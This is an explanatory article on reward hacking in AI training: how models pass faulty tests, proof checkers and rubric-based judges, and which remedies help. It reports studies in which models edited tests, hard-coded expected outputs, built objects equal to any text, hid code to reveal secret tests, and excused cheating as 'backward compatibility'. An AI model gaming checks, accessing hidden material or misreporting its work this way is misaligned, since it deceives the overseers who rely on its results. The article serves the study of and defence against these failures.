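A small change to the weights changes each response's probability p smoothly, even if its reward r can only be 0 or 1. With such a reward, the sum of p times r over all responses is the probability that a response passes. The semantic loss uses the exact value of a similar probability, but a language model has far too many possible responses to sum over, so training estimates the sum from a sample of them.

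Suppose a model writes eight programs for one problem, and each program gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If two pass, the average reward is 0.25. A common type of algorithm subtracts this average from each reward, giving +0.75 to the programs that passed and −0.25 to those that failed. Training then makes the two passing programs more likely and the other six less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

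Training reinforces any high-scoring output the model finds, even a bad program that happens to pass the check and so also gets the +0.75 reward.

### Three tests for a sorting function

Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list of numbers in ascending order, and that a checker runs three tests:

- [2, 1] should give [1, 2]
- [3, 1, 2] should give [1, 2, 3]
- [7, 9, 5] should give [5, 7, 9].

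If a checker tests a sorting program on only three lists, the program can pass by recognising those lists and returning the three expected outputs. It gets the same reward as a correct program even if it returns every other list unchanged and never sorts anything.

The checker could instead run each program on new random lists, some with repeated numbers, and test properties of the results. This table compares three possible checks.

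| Program | Three fixed tests | Random lists: result is in order | Random lists: result is in order and has the same numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts correctly | pass | pass | pass |
| Returns the three expected lists | pass | fail | fail |
| Sorts but drops repeated numbers | pass | pass | fail |
| Always returns an empty list | fail | pass | fail |

A sorting program's output must be in order, but a program that always returns an empty list also meets that constraint. The specification is complete once it also requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. The checker still tests only finitely many lists, but if it picks them after the program is written, the program can't contain the expected results.

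Even a complete specification doesn't help if the model can interfere with the check, for example by rewriting the tests or faking outputs (*Countdown-Code*, 2026). The checker can also have bugs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) warns against accepting printed text as evidence of correctness, because a program can print the right text without implementing the function.

Researchers call these failures *reward hacking*. Strictly, the term means that a model's reward rises while its performance on the intended task falls, but many people use it whenever a model exploits a faulty reward.

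### What a proof checker certifies

A proof checker, such as the one in the programming language Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so a model can't pass with an argument that merely sounds convincing. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), which studies when training teaches a model to bluff, uses a much weaker reward. The model gets it for answering that a statement is derivable, whether or not that is true, and doesn't have to give a proof.

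But a proof checker works on a formal statement, which someone has to translate from ordinary language. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that every list can be sorted and writes, "For every list L, there is a list M in ascending order." This leaves out the requirement that M contain the same numbers as L. The empty list counts as ascending, so a one-line proof can use it as M for every L. The checker correctly accepts this proof, but it doesn't show that L can be sorted. A person has to read the statement to find the mistake, though this usually takes much less work than checking a long proof.

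### Watching a model learn to exploit a checker

To detect reward hacking during training, researchers need a second, more reliable measure of whether each response is correct. *Countdown-Code* uses a number puzzle and compares whether each answer passes the tests with whether it is mathematically correct. Models that learned to exploit these tests also exploited the tests in other coding benchmarks, without being trained to.

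*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested seven faulty versions of an exact checker, each with a fault at one stage. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the faulty versions and scored every response with the exact checker. Training on one lenient version produced a lower true reward than training on the exact checker in every repetition, and the difference was statistically significant in most of them. The model exploited another lenient version even more.

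*Verifier Errors in RLVR* also reports that one language model's reward from the checker rose while its correctness fell. It notes that reinforcement learning can amplify exploits the model learned in earlier fine-tuning, so the exploits may not have originated with a faulty checker.

### Passing tests that contradict the task

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often already trained models exploit tests. They took programming tasks from two benchmarks and changed the tests so that a correct program would fail. In the *one-off* version, they altered one expected output, for example from f(2) = 4 to f(2) = 5. In the *conflicting* version, they kept the original test and added another that expected a different result. They instructed the models to follow the written task, to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, and not to edit the tests, so every pass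 counts as cheating.

Each version of the benchmark has 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which are bug fixes in real software projects, and 103 shorter programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench. GPT-5, the strongest of the eight models tested, passed 76% of the one-off bug fixes and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

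Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected result, or that counted the test's calls to a function and changed the answer on the second call. One task required a value to equal two different pieces of text, so GPT-5 created an object that counts as equal to any text.

The conflicting tasks give clearer evidence of cheating than the one-off tasks, where a model might take the altered test as clarification of a vague bug report. A conflicting task requires one value to equal two different texts, which no ordinary value can do, however the model reads the report.

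Cheating also makes a model's abilities hard to measure. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, described this problem in a June post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

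| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, even though all three are based on the same model and the same attempts. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

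*ImpossibleBench* and METR's test evaluated trained models. They show that models exploit checkers, but not how much of this behaviour the models learned from faulty rewards.

### Tests that reject correct programs

A checker can also be so strict that it rejects correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82.

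In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description mentions a single bug, but its tests cover three. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

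The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed.

Models that have already seen the answer are more likely to pass tests like these. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In another example from the audit, the tests require a parameter that the description doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes in its reasoning.

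This is also a problem with evaluation, but if a designer used the same tests as a reward, a correct solution with the wrong function name would earn no more than a broken one. OpenAI recommended replacing the benchmark with the newer SWE-bench Pro, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too.

### Rules written in ordinary language

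No simple program can check whether a refusal is judgmental or whether medical advice is complete. A designer can instead give another language model a written rule for judging these qualities.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used this approach to train models to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. They broke the desired behaviour into short statements, such as "the response contains a short apology", and had a language model, the grader, estimate the probability φᵢ that each was true. The total reward was

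R = (score for helpfulness) + Σ wᵢφᵢ.

A simple fitting procedure set the weights wᵢ so that better responses would score higher than worse ones. Mu and colleagues labelled only 518 responses by hand and used them to refine the grader's instructions. People then judged the trained models.

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
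| Human safety ratings added | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rules added | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The results depended on how the grader applied the rules as well as on the rules themselves. On the hand-labelled responses, the smallest grader was right 43.8% of the time and the largest 93.6%. Models trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests, even though the written policy was the same.

Later work gives each question its own *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria per question using a reference answer. In one version, the reward is the total weight of the criteria that the response meets, divided by the total weight of all criteria. If the weights are 1, 0.7 and 0.3, and a response misses only the criterion worth 0.7, its reward is 1.3/2, or 0.65. A rubric whose only criterion is "the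 answer is correct" gives the usual verifiable reward.

Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the judge the rubric and asking for one overall mark. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, a model trained this way scored up to 31% higher than one trained with a judge that saw no rubric. But GPT-4o-mini gave both the training rewards and the test scores, so the model may partly have learned to produce answers that this judge scores highly. There was also a gain of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions, which don't have this problem.

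### When the judge misreads the rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the judge. A panel of three leading models then marked the responses using the same rubrics.

With the weaker judge, the reward rose sharply during training while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues also looked at criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied since the previous measurement. On medical questions, the share of these that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. This share can rise even if the judge gets no worse, because the model may run out of real improvements.

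The most common error was to accept a response that met only part of a criterion. Suppose a criterion requires a response to state the dose and warn against alcohol. If the judge accepts responses that give only the dose, training no longer rewards the warning. Judges also credited claims that the response only implied, or accepted text on roughly the right topic. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many errors, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same.

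*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the true reward plus bias and noise. As with errors in majority voting, random noise tends to cancel out, but a model can learn to exploit a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers.

Even an accurate judge can reward worse answers if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the stronger judge against the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness had improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

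The rubrics' weighting helps explain this result. About 90% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to accuracy or avoiding faults. A longer answer can therefore meet more of the criteria while adding false claims. The evidence is limited because each setup was trained only once and the panel consists of language models, which may share biases.

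### When can a reward be exploited?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a *proxy*, the reward used in training, can lead to worse results by the *true reward*, which measures what the designer wants. A policy is a way of choosing actions, possibly at random. Let J₁(π) be the average true reward of policy π, and J₂(π) its average proxy reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which

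J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π′ to π would then raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, but the proxy reward doesn't count the kitchen. If the robot's plan is just a list of rooms to clean, the rewards are unhackable, because a plan with a higher proxy reward never cleans fewer rooms. The rewards become hackable if the robot can act at random.

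| Plan | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the attic and nothing else | 1 | 1 |
| Always clean the kitchen, and the attic nine times in ten | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The attic-only plan has the higher proxy reward and the lower true reward, so the rewards are now hackable.

The main theorem generalises this example. Suppose the available policies include some policy and every slight variation of it. Two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the available policies in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two such sums rank policies differently and neither is constant, small changes in those frequencies can produce two policies that the sums rank in opposite orders.

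The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. It doesn't apply when the policy must be chosen from a finite list. In that case, as long as at least two policies on the list behave differently, every true reward has a useful proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it.

The theorem is a reason for caution with language models, but it doesn't predict that they will hack their rewards. A language model has far fewer weights than there are possible texts, so it can't make every small change to its policy that the theorem requires. Skalse and colleagues also stress that hackable rewards don't always lead to hacking, since training may never reach the harmful policies. They call their definition "arguably too strict".

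*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition of hacking. A proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as a model before reinforcement learning. Hacking occurs when the best policy according to the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. Before such training, a model's programs that pass the three sorting tests may well be correct, but this correlation can break down once training rewards any way of passing. If the panel's judgements without rubrics are right, the medical model ended up worse than the model it started from, which fits this definition.

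### Which remedies have worked?

Zhong and colleagues tested changes to the instructions and to the options open to the model. The table shows cheating rates on conflicting tasks.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Bug fixes | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Bug fixes | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
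| Option to stop and ask for a person | Bug fixes | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | Bug fixes | o3 | 49% | 12% |

Instructions that worked almost perfectly on puzzles had little effect on larger projects. The option to stop helped OpenAI's models much more than it helped Claude Opus 4.1. These changes also leave the tests as they were, so if a designer used the same tests as a reward, cheating would still earn more than stopping, and training could teach the model to ignore the instructions.

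Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the models also did worse on the original tasks. Letting models read the tests but not edit them preserved their performance, but did not stop them from writing code that recognised the tests. Hiding tests also works only if models cannot uncover them, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so.

A better judge, such as GPT-OSS-120B, makes fewer errors in applying a rubric but costs substantially more to run than GPT-4o-mini. Fixing an incomplete rubric means changing its content. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in rubrics and repairs them before training. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise unsound steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each training step, which makes it harder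 for the model to tailor its answers to a fixed list.

Designers can also test the checker. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* recommends *fuzzing*, which means feeding the checker many unusual inputs to find wrong ones that it accepts. Designers can then fix these bugs before training, so the model is never rewarded for exploiting them. Stopping training early can limit the damage from any bugs that remain. With the weaker judge, the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

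Human review finds errors that automatic checks miss, but it isn't reliable either. To create SWE-bench Verified, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. The later audit still found about 82 flawed tasks among those 500. Knowing which tasks o3 kept failing helped the auditors find them. To find tests that are too lenient, reviewers would instead have to examine solutions that pass.

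Language models can do some of this reviewing. In the *ImpossibleBench* experiments, Claude models detected 86% to 89% of cheating on puzzles but only 42% to 65% on bug fixes. In one case the reviewing model missed, Claude Opus 4.1 had made its program follow the faulty test and explained the change as "backward compatibility". *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants known exploits so that a program can detect when a model uses one, without relying on a reviewer's judgement. This method reliably measures use of the planted exploits, but it can't reveal new ones.
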